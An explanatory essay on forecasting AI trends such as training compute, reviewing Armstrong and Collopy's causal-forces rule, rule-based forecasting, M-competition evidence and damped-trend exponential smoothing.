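# Extrapolating AI trends when causal forces push against them

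## What it means for causes to oppose a trend

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity from its own past values, usually by continuing the line those values have followed. AI forecasters rely on it heavily because several of the quantities they track have grown at a fairly steady rate for years. The best known is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI development, and its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at a steady rate forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which is easy to extend to 2030.

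There is also a good reason to doubt that the trend will continue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that yearly spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. If spending then doubled every year, it would exceed today's entire world output in about seven years. The article concludes that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", by which it means AI dramatically speeding up economic growth.

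The forecaster has a fitted line and an argument against extrapolating it, but the argument is ambiguous. It could mean that compute will fall or that it will keep growing, but more slowly. "Compute" could also mean all the world's AI chips, this year's new chips, or the chips that a single company rents. These interpretations lead to quite different forecasts.

### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic scales

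A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. If the factor *g* stays constant, a quantity that starts at *y*₀ reaches *y*₀ × *g*ᵗ after *t* years. On an ordinary chart this is a curve that looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. A logarithmic scale gives every multiplication by ten the same height, which turns the curve into a straight line:

log *y* = log *y*₀ + *t* × log *g*

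The slope is log *g*. For fivefold annual growth, that is log₁₀ 5, or about 0.70, so the quantity grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The doubling time is log 2 divided by log *g*, which here is 0.301 / 0.699 = 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months. The annual growth factor, the doubling time and the orders of magnitude gained per year all describe the same growth rate, and Epoch AI lets the reader switch between them.

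Logarithmic charts make large differences look small. If compute grows fivefold each year, it multiplies by 625 over four years; if it grows threefold, it multiplies by 81. The threefold line looks only somewhat less steep on the chart, but the fivefold trend ends with nearly eight times as much compute. A forecaster can therefore be right that a trend will keep rising, draw a line that looks about right, and still be wrong by a wide margin.

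### Ways of continuing a series

In the standard account, by the Wharton School forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, pure extrapolation uses only a variable's past values, and its basic assumption is that the variable will keep behaving as it has (*Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, 2001). The AI forecasts rest on the same assumption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider it the method's main limitation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. Because extrapolation assumes continuity, it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

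That assumption still leaves a choice of what to continue. The simplest option is the no-change forecast, which sets every future value equal to the latest one. Forecasters also call it a random walk forecast because, as the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains, it is optimal for a random walk, a series whose successive changes are pure chance. If the next step is as likely to go down as up, the last value is the best guess.

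Holt's method also continues the slope. It estimates the current level and slope of the series, updates both with each new observation, and projects the latest slope forward unchanged. According to McKenzie and Gardner, in *Damped trend Modelling*, a large forecasting competition in 1982 showed that projecting a straight line indefinitely often gave forecasts that were too high, or too low where the trend was downward. Their remedy was a damped trend, in which the estimated slope shrinks by a fixed factor at each step ahead, so the forecast gradually levels off.

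A damped forecast flattens because the forecaster trusts the slope less at long range. It doesn't specify when or why growth will slow. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate of the series itself, such as a drop from fivefold to twofold a year that persists. If chip deliveries slip for two quarters and then catch up, the series has only deviated temporarily. The two can look identical in the first few months.

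### Five kinds of causal force

None of these methods uses any knowledge of why the series moves. In *Causal Forces* (1993), Armstrong and Fred Collopy proposed an easy way to add some. They define a causal force as the combined directional effect of all the factors that influence a trend. The forecaster only has to judge which way the factors push on balance, without naming every factor or estimating its strength. The usual alternative, a causal model, needs data on each factor and a forecast of it, and forecasting the factors can be harder than forecasting the series itself.

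Forces fall into five types by how they relate to the historical trend. A series is contrary when its extrapolated trend points in the opposite direction from the force. The last column of the table gives the condition for each type.

| Causal force | Direction of push | Everyday example | Contrary when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up, whatever the past trend | Unit sales of a product in an expanding market | The trend is falling |
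| Decay | Down, whatever the past trend | The cost of making a computer | The trend is rising |
| Opposing | Against the past trend | A shop's inventory relative to its sales | There is any trend |
| Regressing | Toward a known average | A baseball player's batting average | The trend leads away from the average |
| Supporting | With the past trend | House prices in a neighborhood, perhaps | Never |

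Inventory is the simplest example of a series with opposing forces. When stocks pile up, the cost of holding them leads managers to cut back, and when stocks run low, customers go unserved and managers reorder. A rise in inventory is therefore a reason to expect a fall. House prices might have supporting forces, if rising prices make a neighborhood seem more desirable, but Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) report in *Rule-Based Forecasting* that they had not yet found a series with supporting forces among the hundreds they had worked with. This is a problem for Holt's method, which treats every series as though it had them. The method does well on a product with rising sales only because the trend happens to point the same way as the growth force.

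Armstrong and Collopy concluded from this that forecasters should ignore a trend that runs contrary to its causal force and make a no-change forecast instead. In their tests, this rule cut errors on contrary series, and it helped more at longer horizons.

The type of force is a judgment about the period ahead, so it can change while the data stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of mail sent by members of the US Congress. The volume had been growing, and they saw every reason for the growth to continue. If Congress had changed its rules in 1976 to make members pay for their own mailings, the force would have become decay, and the same history would have led to a very different forecast. Armstrong and colleagues also allow for "unknown" forces, a label forecasters should choose when they have too little information, or when the individual factors are clear but push in different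 directions and nobody can tell which will have the larger effect.

By the definition above, AI compute is mostly not a contrary series, even though shortages of power and money weigh on it. The trend is up, and demand and competition also push it up. The usual objection is that obstacles will slow the growth, seldom that the world will end up with less AI computing power than it has now. If the net push is still upward, AI compute is a growth series with a matching trend under Armstrong and Collopy's categories, and their rule doesn't justify dropping the trend. The categories record only direction, so they don't distinguish slowing growth from steady growth, and most of the argument over AI trends is about whether growth will slow.

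### Which series, and what would bend

A cause can oppose a trend in three degrees. It can lower the level, as when a company scraps old chips faster than it installs new ones. It can lower the growth rate, so that the series still rises, but more slowly. Or it can lower only the acceleration, so that a trend that had been steepening stops steepening. The third case matters for the time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues describe a horizon that doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace toward the end. A new obstacle might only return the horizon to its earlier growth rate. That would look like a slowdown to someone who had extrapolated the recent pace, but not to someone who had fitted the whole period.

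Which of these happens depends partly on which series one plots. Suppose, in an invented example, that the number of chips added to a stock each year doubles twice, stays flat for two years and then halves, and that no chips retire. One company holds a tenth of the chips until year 3 and then gets half of all new ones.

| Year | Chips added | Total stock | Growth factor of stock | Company's chips | Company's share |
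|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 3.0 | 3 | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 2.3 | 7 | 10% |
| 4 | 40 | 110 | 1.6 | 27 | 25% |
| 5 | 40 | 150 | 1.4 | 47 | 31% |
| 6 | 20 | 170 | 1.1 | 57 | 34% |

In year 4, additions stop growing, but the stock still rises by more than half and the company has nearly four times as many chips as the year before. Even in year 6, when additions fall, the stock is larger than ever. The claim that growth in compute has ended is therefore true of additions but false of the stock and the company's chip count.

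This arithmetic applies to AI because the largest developers have been gaining share. Epoch AI works through a case in which two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they have little share left to gain, so their growth has to slow toward that of total chip production. A forecaster who fitted a trend line only to those companies' compute would not see the slowdown coming. Epoch AI also notes that flat spending on chips would keep adding to the stock for years, so compute could keep growing after spending levels off.

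The same choice of series determines what a no-change forecast predicts and how cautious it is. If the stock stays constant, nobody adds a chip. If yearly additions stay constant, the stock grows by the same number of chips each year, and its curve keeps flattening on a logarithmic chart. If the growth factor stays constant, the old exponential trend continues.

The problem predates AI. Nominal US gasoline prices rose from 1962 to 1981, and an extrapolation would have continued the rise. When Armstrong adjusts the prices for inflation, most of the rise disappears, apart from a jump in the last three years. Poverty counts are a worse case because even the direction of the trend depends on the measure. Those who measured poverty by income found that the number of poor people was rising, while those who measured it by consumption found that it was falling.

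Causal forces can conflict within a single series. Road deaths in the United Kingdom rose with the amount of driving and fell with improvements in safety, so the total had no clear direction of force. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, call such a series "complex". They split it into the volume of traffic, a growth series, and deaths per unit of traffic, a decay series, so that a forecaster can identify the force acting on each part.

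### Inputs and outputs

AI series divide similarly into inputs and outputs. Compute, data and money are inputs, while test scores and the price of a fixed level of performance are outputs. The obstacles people cite nearly always act on inputs. For example, an electricity shortage limits how many chips a company can run, and it affects test scores only to the extent that scores depend on the number of chips.

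Inputs and outputs are only loosely related. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, can yield a more capable model from the same compute. Sarma and colleagues note that the amount of an input does not by itself determine capability. Inputs and outputs can also grow in different ways. Epoch AI measures growth in training compute as a yearly multiple, while its index of model capabilities has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since late 2024.

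Measures of output, such as test scores, can level off while AI keeps improving, because a test has a maximum score. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. A straight line through those two points crosses 100% in 2025, so the rise had to slow. A forecaster would have learned very little about AI from that slowdown, since it reflected the exam's upper limit.

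### A ceiling, an acting cause and a possible event

The causes that people set against AI trends also differ in when they apply, and this affects what past data can reveal about them.

The stock of human-written text is finite, but for most of the period over which forecasters fitted their trends, that limit was distant. Developers can train on more and more of the text until little remains, and it is an open question how far machine-generated data can replace it. Such a limit is hard to see coming when growth is exponential, because a quantity that doubles every year is only halfway to the limit one year before reaching it. Exponential growth also makes errors in estimating the limit matter less. If the true limit is ten times higher than the estimate, a quantity that doubles every year reaches it only 3.3 years later. Growth may well slow before then as the remaining text becomes expensive,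 but the size of the stock alone does not determine when.

Difficulty building and powering data centers is already working against the trend. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports on a chip-industry forum in October 2026 where research firms listed limits on power, construction speed and funding, along with immature technology. The same firms said that investment in US AI data centers was still accelerating. Recent data points already include any slowdown these limits caused over the period they cover, so a forecaster who fits a line to them and then lowers it for power shortages counts part of the effect twice. To lower the line, the forecaster needs some reason to think the shortage will get worse.

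A coordinated slowdown among AI developers may or may not happen. Prominent calls for one came in September 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that a slowdown could give the companies some financial relief, though public evidence does not establish that costs were the motive for the calls. Past growth rates are almost no help in predicting whether a slowdown will happen, so forecasters need to estimate its probability and make a separate forecast for the case where it does. Lowering the trend slightly to allow for it would probably make the forecast wrong in both cases, too low if developers carry on and too high if they slow down.

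## Experiments on series that run against their expected causes

Most of the direct evidence on extrapolating a trend against its causes comes from two tests that Armstrong and Collopy published in 1993. In one, they adjusted the weight a forecast gave to the trend based on the direction of the causal force. In the other, they dropped the trend whenever it opposed the force.

Both tests used series from the M-competition, the 1982 forecasting competition in which straight-line projections had performed poorly. Armstrong and Collopy took 126 of its annual series, which covered populations, national economies, industries and individual organizations and had a median length of 21 values. They withheld the last six years of each series from the forecasting methods and used those years to measure the forecast errors.

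They also had to decide which force acted on each series. Both authors labeled the series independently, and one relabeled them about three months later. They counted a force as clear only if their labels agreed, the repeated labels matched and neither author felt unsure. They found clear forces for 79 series and unclear ones for 25, and could not identify a force for the other 22. They had little information to work with, since some series had titles no more informative than "Company Data", as Collopy and Armstrong (1992) explain in an earlier paper on the same data.

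### Adjusting the weight on a trend

The weighting test used rule-based forecasting, a system of 99 if-then rules that Collopy and Armstrong introduced in that earlier paper. Most of the rules came from recordings of five forecasting experts talking through how they would forecast six series.

The system combines four forecasts. One assumes no change, and another extends a straight line fitted to the whole history. The other two come from similar smoothing methods, Holt's and Brown's, which extend the recent slope. To estimate a series' slope, the system starts with weights of 20% on the fitted line, 40% on each smoothing method and 0% on the no-change forecast. The rules then adjust these weights according to 18 features of the series, including its causal force.

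If the force agrees with both the long-run and the recent trend, it gives the system no reason to hold back. If the force is unknown, the no-change forecast gets 5% of the weight and the system damps the long-range slope by 5% a year. If the force runs against both trends, no change gets 15% and the damping rises to 10% a year. The damping compounds. With a damping rate *D*, the slope in year *h* is

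estimated slope × (1 − *D*)ʰ⁻¹

so a contrary trend keeps 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its slope in the sixth year, and about half once the weight on no change is included. Other rules add damping for noisy data and nudge the estimated current level in the direction of the force. Altogether, 23 of the 99 rules depend on causal forces.

Armstrong and Collopy ran the system twice, once with the forces specified and once with every force marked as unidentified. They measured accuracy mainly by the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE).

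| Causal forces | Series | Six-year MdAPE, forces unspecified | Six-year MdAPE, forces specified | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79 | 14.34 | 12.28 | −14% |
| Unclear | 25 | 13.03 | 13.93 | +7% |
| All | 104 | 14.26 | 12.53 | −12% |

Forecasts one year ahead improved by only about 4%, which fits the researchers' expectation that causes matter more over longer periods. The increase in error for unclear forces was not statistically significant, but the researchers still advised forecasters not to use a force they cannot identify clearly.

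Causal forces accounted for a fairly small part of the system's success. On the same 104 series, a plain average of several extrapolation methods had a six-year MdAPE of 19.6. The rest of the rule base reduced that to 14.26, and adding causal forces reduced it to 12.53.

The gain on the clear series also probably came mostly from relying more on trends. About 92% of these series had growth forces, and 96% had rising trends. Marking the forces as unidentified made the system extrapolate cautiously, even though most of the trends were moving in the direction of the forces. Specifying the forces removed that caution. The test is therefore better evidence for extrapolating a rising trend in full when the causes support it than for discounting a trend when they don't.

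Collopy and Armstrong had tuned the final version of the rules on 90 of the same 126 series, so the test was not entirely fresh either.

### Dropping contrary trends

The other test applied the rule "do not extrapolate trends if they are contrary to causal forces" by predicting no change for every contrary series. Armstrong and Collopy illustrate this with French inventories, which had been rising despite an opposing force. Holt's method, which extrapolated the rise, had about 1.7 times the error of the no-change forecast over the next six years.

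Twenty of the 126 series were contrary, meaning their trends ran against the direction expected from their causes. One year ahead, the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) on these series was 8.3% for Holt's method, which extrapolates the trend, and 6.8% for a forecast of no change, 18% lower. Six years ahead, the errors were 19.9% for Holt's method and 11.9% for no change, 40% lower.

They then collected four more data sets: quarterly numbers of US Navy personnel in nine pay grades, yearly figures on ten epidemics in China, yearly sales of consumer products, and a mixture of economic and demographic series from public sources. They made forecasts from many starting points in each series and compared the two methods wherever they judged the trend contrary. The long-range forecasts extended six years ahead, or 18 quarters for the Navy data.

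| Data set | Short-range forecasts | MdAPE, Holt's | MdAPE, no change | Long-range forecasts | MdAPE, Holt's | MdAPE, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese epidemics | 121 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 95 | 133.0 | 71.8 |
| Product sales | 60 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 32 | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| Navy personnel | 688 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 535 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Economic and demographic | 74 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 61 | 35.6 | 16.2 |

The no-change forecast was more accurate in all eight comparisons. It reduced error by an average of about 17% across the 943 short-range forecasts and about 43% across the 723 long-range ones, with each data set weighted equally.

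The Navy data supplied nearly three quarters of the forecasts but are weak evidence about causal forces. Armstrong and Collopy reasoned that staffing levels resemble inventories and would often have opposing forces. They suspected that other forces, such as growth, were also at work, but had no information about them, so they defined every Navy forecast as contrary. The comparison shows only that no-change forecasts beat Holt's method on Navy staffing. Each data set counts equally, though, so leaving out the Navy barely changes the averages, which become 16% and 46%.

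The epidemic series have a similar problem. The authors called a trend contrary whenever its second difference was negative, meaning the latest change was lower than the one before. They inferred the causal force from the recent data, so a forecaster could apply the same test without knowing anything about disease.

The authors did judge the forces for the remaining series, which cover product sales, economics and demographics. But they published the comparison of no change with Holt's method only for contrary forecasts. If no change also beat Holt's method on the other forecasts, the causal label added nothing. That is a real possibility for the product sales, which came from the researcher Steven Schnaars. Collopy and Armstrong report that in his study of annual unit sales, forecasting no change was as accurate overall as the other methods.

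The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The 688 short-range Navy forecasts come from nine series, and successive forecasts from one series overlap heavily. Armstrong and Collopy's significance tests gave p-values below 0.001, but such tests treat the forecasts as independent.

The rule doesn't often apply to ordinary economic data. About a fifth of the economic forecasts had contrary trends, so the estimated reduction in average error across all economic forecasts from using the rule was less than 4% one year ahead and almost 9% six years ahead.

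### Two error measures that disagree

Armstrong and Collopy also used the relative absolute error, which divides a method's error on a series by the error of the no-change forecast on the same series. A value of 0.5 means that the method's error was half as large. To summarize many series, they took the geometric mean: multiply the *n* ratios together and take the *n*th root. These are the results for Holt's method, where a value below 1 means that it beat no change:

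| Trend and causal force | Series | One year ahead | Six years ahead | All six years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | 20 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Force not identified | 22 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Consistent | 84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Holt's method comes out 10% better than no change (0.90) six years ahead, on the same 20 contrary series where the MdAPE favored no change by 40%. The paper cites the 1.10 for all six years together but doesn't discuss the 0.90.

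Both results can be correct because the measures treat the errors differently. Suppose Holt's method has errors of 2%, 20% and 24% on three series, and the no-change forecast has errors of 10%, 12% and 18%. The medians are 20% and 12%, so the no-change forecast looks better. But the ratios of Holt's errors to the no-change errors are 0.2, 1.67 and 1.33, and their geometric mean is 0.76, which favors Holt's method. The median doesn't reflect how small Holt's error was on the first series, while the ratio of 0.2 on that series pulls the geometric mean below 1.

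The 0.90 is hard to dismiss as the product of an inferior measure. Armstrong and Collopy chose the MdAPE as their main criterion because earlier studies of these data had used it and because outliers don't affect it, but they credited the relative error with "superior sensitivity and reliability". The relative-error results also contradict their theory. They expected causes to matter more at longer horizons, but the advantage of dropping the trend disappears as the horizon lengthens. For the four additional data sets they give only the MdAPE, so the paper doesn't show whether the two measures disagree there too.

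The table does support the weaker claim that trends deserve less trust when they run against their expected causes. At every horizon, Holt's method did worst on the contrary series and best on the consistent ones, even though the labels were rough and assigned by two non-specialists. It is unclear how much less trust the contrary trends deserve. With 20 series, a few unusually good or bad forecasts can change either measure substantially, and partly discounting the trend might have worked better than either extrapolating it in full or ignoring it.

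The paper's percentages imply that only about six of the 79 series with clear forces had anything other than a growth force, and only about three had a falling recent trend. At most nine of the 20 contrary series can therefore have had clear forces. At least 11 came from the group with unclear forces, for which the weighting test had found no benefit from specifying forces.

The same percentages imply that only about two of the 104 series with identified forces had decay forces. Pessimists about AI compute have in mind a rising series whose causes are expected to push it down, and the M-competition sample contains almost no such series. Most of the contrary series must have been series such as inventories, or falling series that were expected to grow.

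### Replications and criticism

Later work mostly tested the full rule-based system and did little to isolate the rule about contrary trends. *Corrections to rule-based forecasting* (Adya, 2000) reports that a replication of the system found errors in ten of the 99 rules, but fixing them did not noticeably improve accuracy. *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge* (Adya, Collopy and colleagues, 2000) reports that six of the errors were only in the published description.

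That second paper describes the system's entry in the M3-competition, a later contest with 3,003 series. Many of the series had only labels such as "Sales", so Adya and colleagues marked every force as unknown and could not use the contest as a far larger test of causal forces. They also recalibrated the rule for unknown forces and raised the damping for annual data from 5% to 40% a year, so the size of the original discount was evidently not settled.

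Adya and Lusk (2013), in *Rule Based Forecasting [RBF]*, simplified the system to 12 rules that people could apply by hand. They chose the rules partly because of the 1993 result for 20 series, and one of the system's original authors reviewed their selection. Lusk, Balhadjali and Matzner, in *A test of a minimalist rule-based forecasting system*, gave a minimal version to non-experts, whose errors were somewhat smaller than those of simple eyeball forecasts. Neither study shows whether the contrary-series rule works on new data.

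In *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing* (1999), Gardner, an outside critic, used only a damped trend, with no information about causes, and got accuracy roughly comparable to that of rule-based forecasting on the M-competition series.

More than 20 years after the original experiments, the evidence for the rule had hardly grown. In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) proposed 28 guidelines under the general advice to be conservative and found evidence for 21 of them. They counted one paper on modifying trends that conflict with causal forces, with an error reduction of 31%, which equals the average of the short- and long-range reductions that Armstrong and Collopy calculated in 1993.

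Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, objected to applying such advice automatically. They forecast 998 monthly series from the M3-competition with a range of standard methods. On series with both seasonal patterns and trends, only a damped trend and ARIMA (a family of statistical models fitted to each series' own patterns) beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. Both methods allow for a trend. They concluded that a conservative strategy can make forecasts much less accurate and that the evidence for many of the guidelines was slight. Their test used no causal information, so it is stronger evidence against ignoring trends in general than against ignoring trends that run against their expected causes.

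Armstrong's team replied in *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) that some critics doubted whether the rule applied generally but had not challenged its logic or evidence. This somewhat understates the criticism, since Fildes and Petropoulos had questioned the evidence.

### Whether AI series qualify as contrary

In their 2001 handbook chapter, Armstrong and colleagues list unit sales of computers, which are closely related to AI compute, as a growth series because rising incomes, better products, more software and falling prices push them up. Similar forces could push up sales of AI chips, and rule-based forecasting would then extrapolate their rising trend in full. It would also fully extrapolate the falling price of a fixed level of AI performance, since causal forces probably push that price down.

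Mistaking a consistent series for a contrary one is expensive. On the 84 consistent series, the no-change forecast had more than twice the error of Holt's method six years ahead. The 1993 figures allow a rough calculation of how sure a forecaster should be before dropping a trend. Let *p* be the probability that the series is contrary. If we average the relative errors on a logarithmic scale, as the geometric mean does, dropping the trend improves a one-year forecast only if

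*p* × ln(1.30) > (1 − *p*) × ln(1 / 0.60)

which requires *p* to be above about 66%. For all six years together the threshold is about 87%. For the sixth year alone there is no threshold, because Holt's method won even on the contrary series. The MdAPE would give a friendlier answer to the rule, and AI may not behave like these series at all. Still, a plausible story about power shortages would not be enough to reach these thresholds.

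A forecaster could call AI compute contrary only after judging that the net force on it had reversed. For the world's stock of AI chips, the forecaster would have to expect companies to retire computing power faster than they add it. A collapse in investors' willingness to pay would be enough to reverse the force on yearly data center spending, so spending could become contrary while the stock was still a growth series.

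Armstrong and colleagues illustrate a genuine reversal with a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the ecologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich picked five metals whose prices had recently been rising, and Simon bet that their real prices would not be higher ten years later. Better mining methods, substitutes and cheaper transport were pushing prices down, and the long-run trend was also downward. Holt's method, applied afterward, forecast sharp increases, while the rule-based system forecast a rise followed by a decline. Simon won on all five metals. This is one case, chosen after the result was known, but it illustrates a strong argument against a recent trend, because the causes had already been lowering prices for decades. AI compute has no comparable history of decline.

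A forecaster who thinks the forces on AI compute conflict could label them unknown. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the damping rate. Suppose training compute is growing fivefold a year and we damp each year's step on a logarithmic scale. Without damping, compute grows 15,625-fold in six years. With the original 5% damping, it grows about 5,000-fold, and with the 40% that Adya and colleagues adopted for annual data, about 46-fold. Neither rate comes from series that grew nearly this fast. In the M-competition sample, a no-change forecast was typically off by about 26% after six years.

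There is a further mismatch in what "trend" means. Armstrong and Collopy identified contrary series with the additive version of Holt's method, which continues a constant yearly increase. AI forecasters usually continue a constant growth factor. For a quantity that has gone from 1 to 5 to 25, the choices look like this:

| Forecast | What stays constant | Value three years later |
|---|---|---|
| No change in level | The quantity, at 25 | 25 |
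| Additive trend | The latest yearly increase, 20 | 85 |
| Exponential trend | The latest growth factor, 5 | 3,125 |

The selection experiments compared forecasts of the first two types. The argument over AI is mostly about whether growth will fall short of the exponential forecast, and by how much. The experiments did not explore the wide range this leaves between 85 and 3,125.

Percentage errors are also misleading at this scale. A forecast ten times too low has an error of 90%, while one ten times too high has an error of 900%. On AI compute, the MdAPE would therefore tend to be lower for low forecasts, including forecasts of no change, than for high forecasts that missed by the same factor.

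Some AI trends also rest on little data. In an unpublished analysis of Schnaars's annual sales series, Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to improve on the simple rule of predicting no change when a series has fewer than eight observations. Epoch AI's fivefold trend for language models starts only in 2020, but it draws on many individual models and is much stronger than a typical trend in product sales. Armstrong and colleagues also gave little attention to series with an upper limit, such as percentages, so their results offer little help with AI test scores.

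A lower growth forecast is also not automatically the cautious one. Armstrong, Green and Graefe began with the idea that conservative forecasts predict less change, then abandoned it. Their counterexample is a poor country that has just removed large barriers to trade and investment. Cutting its growth forecast would ignore what people know about such reforms. In AI, the known causes include chip orders and data centers already under construction, as well as power shortages.

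A forecaster could apply the contrary-series rule to the growth rate instead of the level. If the growth rate has been steady, a no-change forecast continues the exponential trend. If it has been rising while the causes push it down, the rule would hold it at its latest value, so the forecaster would stop extrapolating the acceleration but still expect rapid growth. The method would project a further slowdown only if the growth rate were already falling, in line with the causes. This seems a sensible way to apply the rule to AI, but Armstrong and Collopy did not test it on growth rates.

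## Forecasting competitions and the damped trend

Armstrong and Collopy's rule about contrary series requires a judgment about causes. A cruder approach is to shrink every slope a little, whatever the causes, because trends tend not to last. Much more evidence supports this approach, which forecasting researchers have tested on thousands of series since the 1980s.

### How a competition works

In a forecasting competition, the organizers collect many real time series and hide the last few values of each. Competitors forecast the hidden values using only the earlier ones, and the organizers score every method on the same series.

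The best-known contests are the M-competitions, led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The first, in 1982, used 1,001 time series, and M3, published in 2000, used 3,003. The University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, held in 2018, used 100,000. All three tested forecasts up to six years ahead for annual series, eight quarters for quarterly series and 18 months for monthly series. Only the annual forecasts therefore look as far ahead as forecasts about AI in 2030.

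### Holt's method and its damped version

With each new observation *y*ₜ, Holt's method updates its estimates of the level, *L*, and the slope, *b*:

*L*ₜ = *α* *y*ₜ + (1 − *α*)(*L*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ₋₁)

*b*ₜ = *β*(*L*ₜ − *L*ₜ₋₁) + (1 − *β*) *b*ₜ₋₁

The new level is a compromise between the observation and the value the method had expected. The new slope is a compromise between the latest change in level and the old slope. The constants *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, and higher values make the estimates react faster to new data. The forecast *h* steps ahead is a straight line:

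*L*ₜ + *h* × *b*ₜ

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping factor, *φ*, which multiplies the old slope wherever it appears:

*L*ₜ = *α* *y*ₜ + (1 − *α*)(*L*ₜ₋₁ + *φ* *b*ₜ₋₁)

*b*ₜ = *β*(*L*ₜ − *L*ₜ₋₁) + (1 − *β*) *φ* *b*ₜ₋₁

The forecast becomes

*L*ₜ + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ʰ) × *b*ₜ

If *φ* is 1, the sum in brackets equals *h* and the method is Holt's. If *φ* is 0, the forecast stays flat at the current level. For values in between, each step adds less than the one before. The sum approaches *φ* / (1 − *φ*), so the forecast levels off at *L*ₜ + *b*ₜ × *φ* / (1 − *φ*). A *φ* above 1 would make growth accelerate, which Gardner and McKenzie thought was probably dangerous in an automatic system.

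Forecasters usually let software choose *α*, *β* and *φ*. In the 1985 study, Gardner and McKenzie used the values that gave the smallest squared errors when forecasting one step ahead over the visible part of each series.

### An example with 2.5-fold annual growth

Suppose a quantity has been growing 2.5-fold a year and a forecaster applies the damped trend to its logarithm. The slope is log 2.5, so the forecast is the current value times 2.5 raised to the power of the sum in brackets. For *φ* = 0.9 and five years, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 = 3.69, and 2.5 to the power of 3.69 is about 29, so the forecast is about 29 times the current value.

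| Years ahead | No damping | *φ* = 0.9 | *φ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 3 | 16-fold | 9.3-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 5 | 98-fold | 29-fold | 12-fold |
| 10 | 9,500-fold | 215-fold | 26-fold |
| Limit | None | 3,800-fold | 39-fold |

Even a *φ* of 0.9 lowers the five-year forecast by 70%. A forecast with a *φ* of 0.9 levels off almost 100 times as high as one with a *φ* of 0.8.

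Damping applies once per time step, so the effect of a given *φ* depends on how often the data are recorded. A *φ* of 0.9 leaves 90% of the slope after a year with annual data, but only 28% with monthly data.

Damping the trend in the logarithm damps the growth rate, whereas Gardner and McKenzie damped the absolute increase per period. *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (Taylor, 2003) introduced an equivalent way to damp growth rates and reported encouraging results on the monthly M3 series.

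### What damping gained on 1,001 series

Gardner and McKenzie tested both methods on the series from the 1982 competition. These are the absolute percentage errors:

| Steps ahead | Mean error, Holt's | Mean error, damped | Median error, Holt's | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
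| All horizons | 18.1 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Damping reduced the mean error by about a tenth and the median error by about half as much, so much of the benefit came from avoiding very large errors. The benefit was also greatest at the longest horizons, but the last two horizons in the table are only a year and a year and a half, because only the monthly series had forecasts more than eight steps ahead.

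The annual series showed no such gain. In a subset of 111 series examined more closely, the software set *φ* below 1 for only about 20% of the annual series, because most had strong trends. Average accuracy on the annual series was about the same with and without damping. For quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were more erratic, the software damped more than 70% of the time and the forecasts improved. The subset had only 20 annual series, so this is weak evidence about annual data in general.

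Damping every series was less successful. FORSYS, a commercial system by Rudolf Lewandowski, reduced all trends according to how noisy the series was. In the 1982 competition it generally had the best median error but a poor mean error, because it sometimes missed by a huge amount. When a series had a strong trend, FORSYS's long-range forecasts fell well below the actual values. Applying a standard discount to AI trends carries the same risk.

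Fitting details mattered even more than damping. The competition's own version of Holt's undamped method had a mean error of 22.9%, against 18.1% for Gardner and McKenzie's version. The two versions differed only in how they set the starting values for the level and slope. Gardner and Acar (2019), in *Fitting the damped trend method of exponential smoothing*, likewise found that better fitting significantly improved the damped trend's accuracy.

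### The later competitions

The damped trend continued to do well in M3, where its average error was 13.6%, compared with 13.0% for the winning method, Theta. Both figures use a symmetric scale, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005), a review of the research, concluded that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series.

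Theta also discounts trends. The version that won M3 fits a straight line to the history and extends the forecast at half that line's slope (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*). Unlike a damped trend, the forecast never levels off.

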